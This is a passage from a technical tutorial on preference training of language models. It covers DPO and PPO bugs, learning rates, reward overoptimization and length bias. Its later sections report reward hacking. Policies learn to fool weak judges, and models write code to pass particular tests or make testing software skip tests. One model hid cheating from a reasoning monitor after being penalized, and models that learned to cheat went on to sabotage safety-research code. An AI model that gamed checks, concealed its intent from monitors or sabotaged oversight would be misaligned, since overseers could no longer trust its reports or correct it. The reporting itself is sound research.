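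Razin and colleagues observed this kind of reversal with "No" and "Never". They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell by more than half. Displacement was worst for pairs whose responses had similar internal representations, and filtering out such pairs reduced it. In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) had found a related problem with mathematics pairs that differ in only a few tokens. Their remedy adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

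Students who build their own Countdown pairs are likely to run into this problem, because two attempts by the same small model at the same puzzle often share most of their text. Pairs from outside models are usually less alike, but the same problem may have occurred when Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model to prefer a 72B model's responses to a 32B model's, and the 8B model ended up worse than it started.

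Some chosen responses may lose a little probability even in a healthy training run. If the reference model wrote both the chosen and rejected responses, the log-ratio of trained to reference probability, averaged over everything the reference writes, can't be positive, because the trained model can't make all of those responses likelier at once. A large drop is worrying when the model's outputs also resemble neither response, so training logs should record the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately.

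### Bugs that come with reinforcement learning

PPO has many more places for bugs than DPO, partly because it computes each token's probability twice, once when sampling the text and again when calculating the update. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes rewriting OpenAI's RLHF code and checking the new version until its learning curves closely matched the original's on two style tasks.

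Many of the details concern the ratio between a token's probability under the current model and its probability when it was sampled. Before the first update on a batch, the two models are the same, so every ratio should equal 1. Ai2 sets PPO to clip the update when this ratio leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2. An error of 0.2 in a token's log-probability gives a ratio of 1.22, which is outside that range even before the first update.

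Dropout can cause such errors because it randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so two passes over the same text yield different probabilities. Lambert and colleagues warn that if the differences are large, PPO could clip every probability ratio and the gradient would be zero. The same noise distorts the estimate of KL divergence, which should be zero at the start of training. They therefore turn dropout off, as OpenAI did in 2019.

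Sampling temperature can cause a mismatch too. When sampling, programs often divide the model's raw scores by a temperature below 1 to make likely tokens more likely. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.7. A program that samples at 0.7 but computes log-probabilities at 1 gets the probability of almost every token wrong. In an informal test of this mistake, Hugging Face found that KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

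When a batch contains prompts of different lengths, the program pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, which causes errors. GPT-2 numbers the positions in a text, and if it counts the dummy tokens, the same sentence gets different probabilities depending on how much padding comes before it. Hugging Face fixed this by numbering only the real tokens. But the generation function in its library already makes that correction, and supplying the corrected numbers again made generation collapse.

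GPT-2 also has no padding token, so people commonly reuse its end-of-text token. If a script then excludes all padding from the SFT loss, it also excludes the genuine end-of-text tokens, and the model never learns to stop. Stopping matters in reinforcement learning too, because Ai2 reads its reward model's score at the end-of-text token. A response that runs into the length limit has no such token, and a score taken mid-sentence means little, so Ai2 gives these responses a fixed reward of −10. OpenAI's 2019 code similarly gave −1 to responses without a full stop, which is why all of Gwern's tunes got the same score.

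A program also has to assign the reward to the right token, usually the last one in the response. One self-study project, which trained GPT-2 with PPO to write negative film reviews, copied the final reward to every token instead. It then used generalized advantage estimation, which computes advantages by blending value predictions from several later tokens. The value model's errors exploded, and by about the sixtieth of 200 rounds the model was repeating a few words endlessly. The project's author concluded that the estimator suits short texts badly and replaced it. But Ai2 uses the same estimator on models with up to 405 billion parameters, and the copied reward is the more likely cause. In Ai2's settings, as in OpenAI's, later rewards count in full, so the value model has to predict the sum of all rewards still to come. For a 50-token response, copying the reward makes that sum fifty times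 too large at the first token.

Hugging Face's otherwise good guide adds β times the log-ratio to the reward in its worked example of the KL penalty, but this term has to be subtracted to work as a penalty. A student who followed the example literally would reward the model for moving away from its reference.

Some faults become visible only in a larger model. Hugging Face found one in Adam, an optimizer that adds a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch, the library most students use, shrinks that constant early in training, to about a thirtieth of its nominal size at the first step. TensorFlow, which OpenAI used, keeps it fixed, so PyTorch's first updates are larger. After two rounds, the PyTorch version's KL divergence was about six times that of OpenAI's version, and PPO had clipped over four times as many ratios. With the smallest GPT-2, performance was roughly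 the same either way, so a student who tested only that model would have thought the code was correct. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam made the KL divergence and reward spike early on. In one run the KL divergence reached 17.5, nearly three times the intended level of 6.

### What PPO costs

In Ai2's closer comparison, which used the same prompts for both methods, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines (about 56 machine-hours), while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO's average scores were similar to DPO's but slightly lower. PPO also needs a reward model, and training the final one for the 8B model took nine hours on eight GPUs.

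The difference in cost makes DPO look more dependable than it is. For the price of one PPO run, Ai2 could run DPO with fourteen different settings and keep the best. Lambert and colleagues say that PPO might well improve with more compute or tuning. Cost limits students even more. When Hugging Face tried to reproduce OpenAI's summarization experiments, training was brittle and the model overfitted. Each run took almost four days on a machine that costs about 31 dollars an hour, for a total of nearly 3,000 dollars, or twelve times an Ohio State student's credit.

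On a small task, PPO takes little enough compute to tune. The film-review project included more than fifty runs. In the first set of six, five settings raised the average reward by only about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sixth, with a weaker KL penalty and a stronger bonus for varied output, raised it by about 0.65. Anyone who stopped after the first five would have concluded that PPO barely works. Higher reward did not always mean better reviews, and some later runs mainly produced strings of words like "awful" and "terrible".

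DPO also needs hardware for a frozen reference model, which takes up a second GPU in Stanford's CS336 supplement. Ai2 instead computed and stored the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training. It also processed the chosen and rejected responses in separate passes instead of joining them into one double-sized batch. These changes reduced memory use and left training losses nearly identical. Both would help a student with one GPU, provided that the stored log-probabilities are computed without dropout.

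Large reinforcement-learning runs also fail in ways that single-GPU runs don't. Lambert and colleagues trained Tülu 3 405B on 256 GPUs and occasionally had to restart because of communication timeouts and hardware failures. To keep the GPUs busy, they generated responses on some while training on others, so the training data could lag behind the current model by a varying amount. They made runs easier to reproduce by always training on the second most recent batch of responses.

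### Learning rates that do not transfer

Ai2's first attempts at reinforcement learning for Tülu 3 70B used a higher learning rate than the final run. The KL divergence could explode early in training, and the average score dropped noticeably. The final run used 10<sup>−7</sup>, a third of the 8B model's rate, and its KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout. Lambert and colleagues think the lower learning rate probably explains this. The KL penalty may also have contributed, but they give its coefficient, β, as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. If 0.7 is right, the strong penalty could account for much of the low divergence. Anyone copying the recipe has to guess which value to use.

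Lower learning rates for larger models may not be a general rule. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) found in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that Ai2's own base models needed significantly higher rates than the Llama models had. The table gives the final rates in units of 10<sup>−7</sup>.

| Model | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 2 | 1 |
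| OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 20 | 5 |

The largest OLMo 2 model has the highest learning rate in both columns. Its DPO rate is ten times that of Tülu 3 70B, although Tülu 3 70B is only about twice as large. For reinforcement learning, the 32B model used GRPO and the others used PPO, which may explain part of the difference in the second column but doesn't affect the DPO comparison. Walsh and colleagues don't say why their models needed higher rates. This may be because OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs of each layer, while Llama normalizes the inputs, but nobody has tested this in these experiments.

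Lambert and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Llama at 70B partly because developers commonly do so for larger models, and at 405B they could do very little tuning. Their small sweep at 70B shows that the data matters as well, since changing the preference mixture reversed the ranking of two rates for the same model size, loss and β. On one mixture, the highest rate they tried, 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, gave the best average, 72.7 against about 71.1 for the lower rates. On the mixture they finally chose, that rate gave 71.1 and 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> gave 74.4.

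Published learning rates are only starting guesses for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Stanford pair stopped their sweep at 10<sup>−6</sup>, the rate that Ai2 chose for OLMo 2 7B and half the rate for the 32B model. Continuing the sweep to 10<sup>−5</sup> would have shown whether they had stopped too early.

### Checks that work at any size

A student can test DPO code for bugs in a few minutes by training on ten pairs until the loss approaches zero. A model with half a billion parameters can easily memorize ten preferences, so if the loss won't fall, either the code has a bug or a setting is too extreme for the model to learn at all. For PPO, the program should print the ratios and the KL divergence before the first update. If the ratios aren't 1 or the KL divergence isn't 0, there is a mismatch somewhere. These tests don't depend on the size of the model, and they take almost no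 compute compared with a sweep.

Equalities like these can't catch every bug, so it also helps to compare against a second implementation, which is how Ai2 found its loss-averaging fault. The fault can affect results. In tests for OLMo 2 7B, Walsh and colleagues kept the learning rate and number of passes the same and got an average score of 49.8 when they summed the loss over tokens and 48.3 when they averaged it. A student can run the same pairs through TRL and the class code and compare the first few losses.

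PPO can work in larger pipelines, even if small experiments make it look hopeless. Ai2 used it for the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 and of the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2. After the first PPO run on OLMo 2 13B, the model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model. Ai2 kept using PPO and ran it twice more, first on GSM8K problems alone and then on MATH problems alone, and both scores ended up higher.

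DPO has a reputation for stability partly because its failures are hard to notice. PPO generates responses throughout training, so a student watching the log can see them turn into repeated words within a few rounds. DPO generates none during training, and its loss can go down while the model gets worse. A student who evaluates only at the end finds out after the budget is spent. Sampling and reading twenty responses every hundred updates would give a student using DPO the same early warning.

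## Overoptimization against learned and checkable rewards

A stable, correctly coded and sensibly tuned training run can still produce a worse model, because the proxy reward it optimizes no longer matches true quality. This can happen whether the proxy is a reward model, an LLM judge or a program, though the damage appears in different places.

### Why the score and true quality come apart

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary by the same amount. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because the error accounts for half of its high score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If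 quality and error both follow a normal distribution, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as training goes on. A reward model learns from a limited range of responses. If longer answers in that range are usually better, it may learn to reward length itself. The model in training can then write answers far longer than any in the reward model's data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and think it explains most of the decline they measured.

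### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Researchers have to measure quality throughout training to see it fall, and human ratings at every step would cost too much. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. The policies, meaning the language models they optimized, had 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They ran PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

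They also tested best-of-n sampling, which is the selection step of Meta's rejection sampling without the training that follows: the reward model keeps the best of *n* responses. Selection alone still changes the distribution of responses, so it has a KL divergence from the original model. Rank everything the model might write by proxy score, with *u* running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Taking the best of *n* multiplies the probability of a response at rank *u* by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives

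$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing among 4 responses gives a KL of 0.64, among 16 gives 1.8, and among 1,000 gives 5.9, whichever reward model does the choosing.

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

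*R* is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, in standard deviations, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how soon the reward model's errors start to cancel that gain. (Gao and colleagues write the constants as α and β, but their β is not the KL coefficient.) They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

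The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at *d* = *a*/2*b*. For reinforcement learning, set the slope to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

With invented constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, where *d* = *e*<sup>1.5</sup>, or 4.48, which is a KL of about 20. With a worse reward model that has *b* = 0.5, the peak is at *d* = *e*, or 2.72, a KL of only 7.4.

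| *d* | KL | Gold reward, *b* = 0.4 | Gold reward, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.63 | **1.36** |
| 4.48 | 20 | **1.79** | 1.12 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | −0.32 |

Raising *b* by a quarter lowers the best reachable reward by about a quarter, but it cuts the KL at the peak by nearly two-thirds. A student who trains to a KL of 20, because that was right for someone else's reward model, overshoots the peak. Continuing to 64 leaves the model worse than it was before training. The student can't detect this from the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to *d* in the experiments.

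### What changed with size and data

The size of the reward model mattered most. In reinforcement learning, *a* was about the same for every reward model, while *b* fell smoothly as they got larger, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better gold score, but four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one. A student who trains a reward model on all of UltraFeedback has well over 2,000 comparisons, but one who samples 1,000 pairs to save time has too few.

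Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and examined the effect of dataset size more closely. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best reachable gold reward grew linearly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. A linear fit to log *M* was almost as good, while fits to *M* and √*M* were much worse. Returns diminish fast under either of the better fits, and √(log *M*) increases by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

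Their theory also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow with log *M*. Going from 10,000 pairs to the 271,409 in the Tülu 3 mix for the 8B model would justify about 3.3 more units of KL. That figure indicates only the direction of the change, because Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They tested only best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, and in the 2022 experiments PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. A KL limit that works for one algorithm is therefore no guide for another.

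Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6B policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the 1.2B one, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. At any given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their PPO settings.

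The formula also suggests why Meta's repeated rounds are useful. Suppose developers train a fresh reward model for each of *k* rounds, each round covers a distance of *d*/*k*, and the constants stay the same. The final gold reward is then higher by *bd* log *k* than with a single round. In the example with *b* = 0.4, three rounds that cover 4.48 in total reach 3.76 instead of 1.79. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and the assumption that distances add up is generous. Each extra round also adds less than the one before, because the gain is logarithmic in *k*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from retraining reward models on new human feedback.

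### Overoptimization without a reward model

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit, because the model in training serves as its own reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant whose loss becomes zero once the margin reaches a fixed size), with seven values of β for each. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

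With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Models only weakly constrained by β peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data, which fits Ai2's sweep, where one pass beat three. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, but a parabola in *d*, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well, so the exact shape of the rise and fall remains uncertain. Training loss did not help locate the peak, since among DPO models it had little or no relation to the win rate.

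The 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models at the same β, and it started getting worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model degraded less, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization.

### Whether small models overoptimize sooner

These two studies seem to disagree about small models because they changed different things. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while they changed the policy. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model, and both studies found that small reward models fail sooner. Still, the agreement is loose. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and the 1B Pythia model got worse early partly because it had moved further along the curve. Both studies also used models that are now several generations old.

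*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names the correct first-line drug", and an LLM judge decided which criteria the response met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, OpenAI's open 120B model. Three leading models from different companies judged the same criteria for evaluation only. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and counted how many of them all three outside models rejected.

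With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was false rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, 15 to 28 per cent of the new credit was false, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical runs with 14B and 32B policies, the false share started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

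In the toy-scale study *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B on GSM8K, then ran GRPO with an LLM judge as the reward. The judge sees the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and the reward is its probability of answering "yes, correct". The table shows the 0.5B policy before and after 150 steps. The second column gives the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

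| Judge | Judge's ranking accuracy | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The same policy kept its accuracy when trained against a 7B judge and lost nearly all of it when trained against a 1B judge. Wang points out that these runs don't show the rise and fall of the 2022 curves, because held-out accuracy never rose much. Judges that ranked solutions better were fooled less, but with only twelve combinations of policy and judge, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap in ability between judge and policy. The effect of policy size was inconsistent. The 1.5B policy fooled the 3B judge later than the 0.5B policy did, but both fooled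 the 7B judge at about the same time.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies peaked earlier in training. They trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using online DPO with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold judge was a 32B model fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. With a 4B judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best when the runs ended, at about step 460. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, though the 8B policy's peak was the highest. The peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL, so a larger policy may simply reach the same KL in fewer steps.

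Larger judges helped here too, even when they were larger than the policy. With judges that answered immediately, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of about 136 points on the gold judge's Elo scale, or a win rate of about 69 per cent against the weaker policy. That estimate comes from a line fitted to a small grid of runs and isn't a reliable forecast.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that take images and text, reports the opposite trend as the policy grows. With the paper's better reward and unambiguous data, the rate of reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the task as intended) fell from 25.5 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 11.9 per cent at 32 billion.

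| Study | Method | Policy sizes | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | PPO | 1.2B, 6B | Peaks at almost the same KL |
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, IPO, SLiC | 1B to 6.9B | Overoptimizes less |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GRPO, rubric judge | 7B to 32B | None |
| Wang | GRPO, LLM judge | 0.5B, 1.5B | Depends on the judge |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO, reasoning judge | 0.6B to 8B | Peaks earlier, and higher |
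| *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* | Reinforcement learning | 2B to 32B | Hacks less |

There is therefore little evidence outside DPO that small policies overoptimize sooner. The evidence that weak judges and small reward models lead to earlier overoptimization is much more consistent. A student who trains a half-billion-parameter reward model and optimizes against it should expect an early peak, mostly because of the reward model. The same policy trained against a strong judge might not peak within the budget.

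It may also be hard to reach the peak gold rating in a short run. When Raychev and colleagues varied β in online DPO from 0.1 down to 0.002, the loosest setting (0.002) had the highest gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strictest (0.1). Many student runs probably stop before the peak, and tightening the KL penalty would make those runs worse.

A more accurate judge isn't always better to train against. Raychev and colleagues saved their 4B reasoning judge at several points during its own training. The version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2 per cent of test pairs produced better policies than a later version that agreed on 82.3 per cent. The test pairs come from a fixed set of stories, but during policy training the judge has to rate whatever the policy has learned to write. Choosing a reward model by its accuracy, which students often report as the main result of reward-model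 training, can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

### Exploits that show in the text and exploits that don't

When GPT-2 trains against the sentiment classifier, a student can see overoptimization by reading a few samples, because a string of "awful" and "terrible" is clearly not a film review. Larger reward models can have equally obvious faults. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which a developer would notice after reading twenty outputs.

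The errors that stronger judges miss are subtler. In one of Wang's runs, the policy is given a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this solution a reward of 0.82. The solution has the format, length and tone of a correct one, and a reader who skims it would accept it too.

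Rubrics leave similar gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 false credits by cause. Judges often credited a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. They also credited claims that the response only implied, or that were merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so studying the weak judge's errors would show what kinds to expect from the strong one.

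A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even with the strong judge, the outside models preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Reading a handful of outputs probably wouldn't reveal these losses, because each answer looks thorough.

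One check needs only the policy's own probabilities, so it costs much less than a panel of judges and a student could afford it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the policy is learning to write without the rubric the way it writes with it. In all four main runs, this gap closely tracked the outside judges' score, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs.

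### A class project that graded itself

One team in Stanford's 2025 CS224R class trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with SFT and then DPO, using a DPO learning rate thirty times the highest the stuck pair had tried. The students then applied best-of-n to the finished model, sampling three to five responses per prompt and keeping the one that Nvidia's 70B reward model scored highest. They reported win rates of 80.25 per cent after SFT, 86 after DPO, 90 when they ordered the training examples from easy to hard, and 95 with best-of-n.

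The final gain is hard to interpret because the same reward model chose the responses and judged the comparisons. A model exactly as good as its opponent would win 83 per cent of comparisons if it submitted whichever of five responses the judge scored highest, because its five responses and the opponent's one are each equally likely to get the top score. This would be true even if the scores were arbitrary. The selected responses were probably somewhat better, and the best of five has a KL of only 0.8, which makes serious overoptimization unlikely. Measuring how much better they were required a second judge.

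The gain from DPO is easier to trust, because the students trained on UltraFeedback's labels and evaluated with a different model. But it also hid failures. When asked who first walked on the Moon, the DPO model credited all three Apollo 11 astronauts and then repeated itself until it reached the token limit.

### When a program gives the reward

It is very hard to get a wrong final answer past a program that checks it, so in RLVR the proxy and gold rewards nearly coincide on the trained skill. Overoptimization instead appears as worse performance on other skills. When Lambert and colleagues lowered the KL penalty in their RLVR runs for Tülu 3, the model moved further from its starting point and its average across all benchmarks generally fell. The 8B runs that beat the released model on GSM8K also tended to do worse elsewhere. A plot of GSM8K scores alone against KL would show no visible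 peak.

A KL penalty offers limited protection here because training computes KL only on responses to the training prompts. A model can stay close to its reference on mathematics problems and still change how it answers medical questions. Gains on checkable instructions can also fail to carry over to new constraints, as Ai2 found with its persona data.

A rising training reward can also overstate how much the model has learned. As a control, Wang repeated the recipe with the correct answer as the reward. The 0.5B policy's share of correct solutions during training rose from 23 to 47 per cent, but its accuracy on held-out problems did not detectably improve. The held-out tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token. Training had mostly made the model's random samples resemble its greedy answer, which was already right a third of the time. The 1.5B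 policy improved on held-out problems by about 5 points. Students who plot the reward from their Countdown runs get the same kind of curve, so they should test the final model with greedy decoding before claiming that it reasons better.

In production, the program that checks the model's output is often a set of software tests, and the model can interfere with them. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes how the released model sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

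OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a reasoning model in training learned to end a program before all its tests had run and to make the testing software skip tests. Researchers found these exploits by having another model read the first model's reasoning before it acted, which often described the plan openly. In an experiment, they then penalized reasoning that mentioned cheating. The model kept exploiting the tests but wrote about it less, which made the exploits harder to detect.

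Learning to exploit a faulty reward can also make a model behave worse outside the task. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that used real coding tasks from its production training, chosen because they were exploitable. The researchers first gave the model information about ways to cheat on such tasks. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging code meant for safety research. Because the researchers described the exploits beforehand, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, but it suggests that a developer who checks only coding scores could miss the most serious effect of a faulty reward.

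### Drawing the curve in a class project

A student can draw the best-of-n curve without training a policy. They would use their SFT model to sample 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then score all 12,800 with their own small reward model and a much larger one. For each *n* up to 64, they would take the response to each prompt that the small model ranks highest among *n* samples, and average each model's scores for those responses across prompts. This covers KL values up to about 3.2. If the small model is weak enough, the larger model's average score should flatten or fall as *n* grows, while the small model's keeps rising.

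The exercise teaches the shape of the curve and why a developer needs a measure that training doesn't optimize, but it makes that measure look easier to find than it is. The exercise treats the large reward model as the truth, whereas for a company training a leading model it would be another proxy. Raychev and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 32B gold judge. In one of their best-rated settings, 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line. When a separate 235B model compared policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it chose the kind that the gold judge favoured in 42 of 80 comparisons, little better than chance.

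The class curve also tracks only one measure of quality. That is nearly enough for a GPT-2 that writes film reviews, because little besides sentiment can get worse. An assistant would have a separate curve for each benchmark, each with its own peak, and the developer has to choose one stopping point for all of them. Ai2 chose that point for Tülu 3 by MATH and IFEval scores, so any skill that neither test measures could have been getting worse.

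## Side effects on length, agreement, refusals and variety

Preference training also changes behaviors that few benchmarks measure directly. A model may write longer answers, agree with the user more often, refuse different requests, or give nearly the same answer every time. These changes often start from a small bias in the data or the judge that training amplifies.

### Length

LLM judges tend to rate more detailed responses as more helpful, and so did many of the people who labelled earlier datasets. Pairs labelled by model size also favour longer responses, because larger models write more. Ettinger and colleagues measured this length bias in Olmo 3's preference data before correcting it. In one of every five pairs judged by GPT-4.1, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens (roughly 400 words) longer than the rejected one. In one of every five pairs that prefer a 32B model's response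 to a 0.6B model's, the difference was at least 564 tokens.

An early paper, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), found a strong correlation between the lengths of 4,000 responses from an SFT model and their scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless pairs. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the quality gains from a real reward model. They also tried DPO on three datasets, and the average response grew from 59 to 68 tokens on the first, from 203 to 248 on the second and from 100 to 164 on the third.

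DPO lengthens answers even though it has no separate reward model to favour long ones. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) cites an analysis in which DPO models wrote responses almost twice as long as those in their training data, and attributes this to the algorithm as well as the labels. Ai2's length-normalized loss is meant to remove the algorithm's contribution. The bias is also hard to detect in advance. According to work reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the reward implicit in a DPO model is only weakly related to length on the training pairs, but substantially related to it on the responses that the trained model writes.

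Repeated rounds make the length bias worse, because long winning responses in one round become training targets in the next. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a DPO model's own implicit reward to label new pairs. At first, the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length term added to the reward, they were on average 21 characters shorter than the losing ones.

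Longer answers also inflate the scores that developers use to judge the training. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measures this effect in Tülu 2, Ai2's earlier recipe. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points at 7B, 6.5 at 13B and 8.3 at 70B. Comparing the model's answers with reference answers of similar length reduced these gains to 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0. Length therefore accounted for about a third of the apparent improvement at 7B and a sixth at 70B, and most of the gain was real.

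For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, Ai2 dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The filter shortened the model's answers considerably and lowered its scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, where longer working helps. Ai2 kept the model with shorter answers because staff who read them almost always preferred it.

The shorter model then overtook the other one during reinforcement learning. Its scores rose more steadily, while runs that started from the higher-scoring DPO model showed signs of instability earlier. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the 8,000-token response limit explains this at 7B, since a model that uses fewer tokens per reasoning step can fit more reasoning into a response. They did not test the conjecture, and they give no scores for the comparison. Still, a developer who chose the DPO model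 for its benchmark average would have picked the worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

Length changes are easy to see in a half-billion-parameter model and can be measured by counting tokens. One student in Stanford's 2025 CS224R class fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 0.5B on UltraFeedback's preferred responses and found that it wrote far too much. When asked about buying a house in Lisbon or London, it greeted the user and then repeated "Confidence: 95%" until it reached the length limit. It won 43.8 per cent of comparisons against Alibaba's tuned version. The student then added a penalty to the SFT loss, proportional to the square of the number of tokens by which an answer exceeded the example, and the win rate rose to 54.9 per cent.

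This failure probably had little to do with length bias in the labels. SFT doesn't optimize for a judge's preferences, and the model had made many passes over the data, which encourages loops. Some of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses were instructed to state their confidence, which would explain the phrase. The penalty may not have fixed the repetition either. The number of tokens in a sampled answer doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so adding it to the loss produces no gradient unless the code treats it as a reward. The student also adopted stricter early stopping between the two runs, and that alone might have fixed the repetition.

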